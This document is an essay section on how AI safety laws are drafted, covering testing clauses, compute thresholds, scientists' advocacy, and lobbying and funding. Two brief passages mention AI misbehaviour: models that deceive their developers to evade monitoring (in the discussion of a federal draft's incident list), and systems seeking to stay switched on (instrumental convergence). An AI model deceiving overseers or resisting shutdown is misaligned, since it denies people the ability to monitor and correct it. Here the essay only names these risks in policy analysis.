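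If a rule requires testing "where appropriate", a developer that doesn't test can argue that its decision was reasonable, for example because its new model closely resembles an old one that caused no trouble. The EU's code of practice also lets a company do without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find adequate experts. But unlike "where appropriate", the code specifies these two grounds, so a regulator can check them.

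Only the third version requires a developer to change what it does after a dangerous result, but it still leaves gaps. A developer could tune the model until novices succeed 1.9 times as often, or keep it in-house and use it for research. It could release an altered copy a week after passing the test, because the clause does not specify how much change makes a new model. A rich company might decide that being first to market is worth losing 3 per cent of revenue. The clause also covers only biological weapons, so on cyberattacks it is weaker than the bare duty.

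The most important detail may be what happens when the testing body is late. The clause above forbids release until the body reports, so an understaffed agency could hold up releases across the industry by falling behind. Companies would lobby to allow release by default instead, and if they succeeded, any model could go out untested whenever the agency was busy. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might reduce the problem by being faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

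Researchers can run this exercise on existing texts. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined what the framework's provisions make possible for OpenAI's leadership, board and internal safety advisers. Publishing the same kind of analysis of a bill before the vote would show legislators how a qualifier weakens it.

### Lessons the record supports

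A drafter should state the object of a duty in the same phrase as the duty. Article 36 did this with "over individual attacks", but people soon dropped those words, and governments were still arguing over the object of control in 2026. A few words can also change what an AI bill covers. California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths could come from a "single incident". The federal draft of June 2026 left those words out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a model helped sixty poisoners kill one person each, the federal definition could cover it and the state definitions would not. But the federal draft was narrower in its list of reportable incidents, which left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring.

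Researchers should propose a measure along with the term. In Geneva, the limits on duration and area outlasted the word "meaningful". Those limits had no numbers, so researchers should also suggest a figure, or at least name who will set one.

Researchers who want to shape policy language need someone present when the text changes. A provision on outside evaluators was added to SB 53 and removed within about two months, too fast for a group that reads only published drafts. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, employs Nathan Calvin, whom an event notice on its website describes as a central figure behind the law. Individuals have also carried ideas from one text to the next. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the EU code and the report that shaped SB 53. CSIS found voices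 from the Global South conspicuously absent from this circuit. Article 36's thirteen years in Geneva show that attendance does not guarantee much.

Researchers who meet with lawmakers should also listen to them. Readers of *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a post about ControlAI's meetings, warned against arriving with talking points that ignore what a lawmaker can do, and one who had worked in policy agreed that this mistake was likely.

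A group should also say in advance which words it considers essential. The evidence for this is indirect, because the campaigns described here mostly learned which words were crucial by losing them. Article 36's concession in 2016 that other adjectives would do was reasonable, but it did not list as prominently what it would refuse to give up. A published list would let friendly delegations recognise a bad compromise in late-night negotiations, though it would also show opponents which words to attack.

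### Definitions that age

Fixed definitions go out of date and can end up covering too little or too much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that a threshold gradually stops catching dangerous models as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. The number of models above the threshold also grows. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about eighteen models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in May 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

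California's higher threshold has the opposite problem. By the same estimates, only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, exceeded 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Mythos, which prompted the White House to consider government review of new models in April, was not among them, though Anthropic still publishes a framework under SB 53.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. A small, powerful model built with another technique could have fallen outside the law. The final act dropped the reference to distillation.

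Britain's definition of frontier AI compares each model with the best of its day instead of using a fixed threshold. But a model that could help make a weapon this year can still do so next year, when it is no longer near the frontier. The EU has a fixed threshold but also lets its AI Office designate models below it. An early version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, but only the legislature could have extended the law to them.

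Researchers who propose a threshold should also propose who may change it and what evidence would justify a change. The power to revise a rule can be used to weaken it, as when Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so the company bound by the rule probably should not hold that power.

### Can scientists campaign and keep their credibility?

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for scientists in politics. A pure scientist stays out of politics, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker sets out the range of options so that others can choose. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke wrote that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". He objected to stealth advocacy, in which scientists claim to be reporting facts while using their authority to push a policy.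 In a later lecture summary, *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, he said that whether scientists should advocate is a trivial question, since of course they should, and that they ought to ask why, how and with what consequences.

The invented threshold in the third draft clause shows how easily a researcher could slip into stealth advocacy by presenting a judgement about acceptable risk as a finding. Scientists can measure how much a model helps novices, but that measurement doesn't determine whether twice the success rate is too much and 1.9 times is tolerable. A researcher who instead offers legislators three possible thresholds, with the likely consequences of each, is closer to an honest broker and may get a better hearing from people who distrust the campaign.

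Experiments about climate scientists suggest that open campaigning slightly reduces trust in them. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which Americans saw profiles of two scientists, only one of whom was an activist. In the first study, with 491 participants, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, but was no less persuasive. In the second, with 636 participants, civil disobedience also reduced trust in the scientist's field. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that, among 2,856 Americans, a scientist who joined a protest did not lose credibility, and the protest did not change support for the policy.

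The studies' designs may explain the difference. Thürmer and colleagues had each participant read both profiles, which draws attention to the contrast. Dablander and colleagues showed each participant one story and did not include a comparison with a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether.

Thürmer and colleagues describe another experiment, on writing opinion articles, which is closer to drafting a bill than marching is. Climate scientists gained credibility when their articles offered information and suggested education campaigns, but the gain disappeared when they recommended regulation. All of this evidence concerns climate scientists and the general public. Legislators meet advocates every day and may react differently to an AI researcher with a draft clause.

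### When do experts get their way?

Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts with a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. He expected these communities to have most influence when officials are uncertain, especially after a shock, and when members hold posts inside governments and international bodies. Where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts disagree, officials tend to decide on political grounds. One of the studies he introduced found that experts could agree only on matters removed from "the political whirl".

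AI safety researchers meet some of these conditions. They have had the uncertainty and the shocks, and they have had places in government since Britain and the United States founded their testing institutes. But the wider field does not share their picture of the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed did not know "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58 per cent. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that people should take catastrophic risks seriously. A minister who asks a random AI expert will probably hear that the worry is reasonable, but not the terms that safety researchers want in the law.

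The Mythos episode shows that a shock can put an idea on the government's agenda, but that without broad agreement the idea may be weakened before it becomes policy. In the spring, the White House considered an order requiring companies to prove powerful models safe before release. The order it issued in June set up a voluntary scheme instead.

A close-knit community may mistake its own habits for consensus. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that the community's networks and shared jargon help it influence policy more than its size would suggest, and that it risks becoming too uniform in its thinking. The 2026 paper proposes that researchers publish their evidence and the results of attempts to disprove their claims, so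 that outsiders can challenge them. For a policy term, that would mean publishing the definition along with the cases it handles badly.

### Who pays for the words?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fortune (2023) listed the senators whose offices hosted fellows, including the majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI, two of them Republicans. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Tim Stretton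 of the Project on Government Oversight thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

People also move into government and industry from GovAI in London. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Senate and Google DeepMind among the places where alumni of its programmes went that year, so one organisation's programmes supply people to a government testing body, a legislature and a company that both may scrutinise. Placing someone in an office does not prove that the person changed a clause, and small foreign ministries and Senate offices need technical help from somewhere. But the concern about influence is fair, especially since CSIS found that some of the civil society groups active on both the EU code and the American state bills had the same philanthropic funders. Their apparently independent agreement may partly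 reflect one funder's views.

Industry has far more people working to influence AI policy than safety groups do. More than 3,500 US federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 in the British technology ministry's recorded meetings on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The same study describes how a small group can still win support. With about three staff on the work in Britain, ControlAI persuaded 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

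Its writers, who disclose that their community collaborates with ControlAI, rank this among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics. By their own figures, it was slightly slower than the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership in 2011. Only 93 of ControlAI's signatories sit at Westminster, or about six a month, while the People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or seven a month. ControlAI's result is still impressive, because the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a popular cause. Signing shows that a politician has adopted the campaign's language, but the shutdown amendment is a better test of what signatures achieve.

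AI companies now fund the safety side as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, while a rival group planned to spend $125 million on supporters of lighter regulation. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that technology companies now use talk of future dangers to put off regulation, much as tobacco companies once used calls for more research. An advocate who takes Anthropic's money and then proposes a threshold that Anthropic already meets will find this criticism hard to answer.
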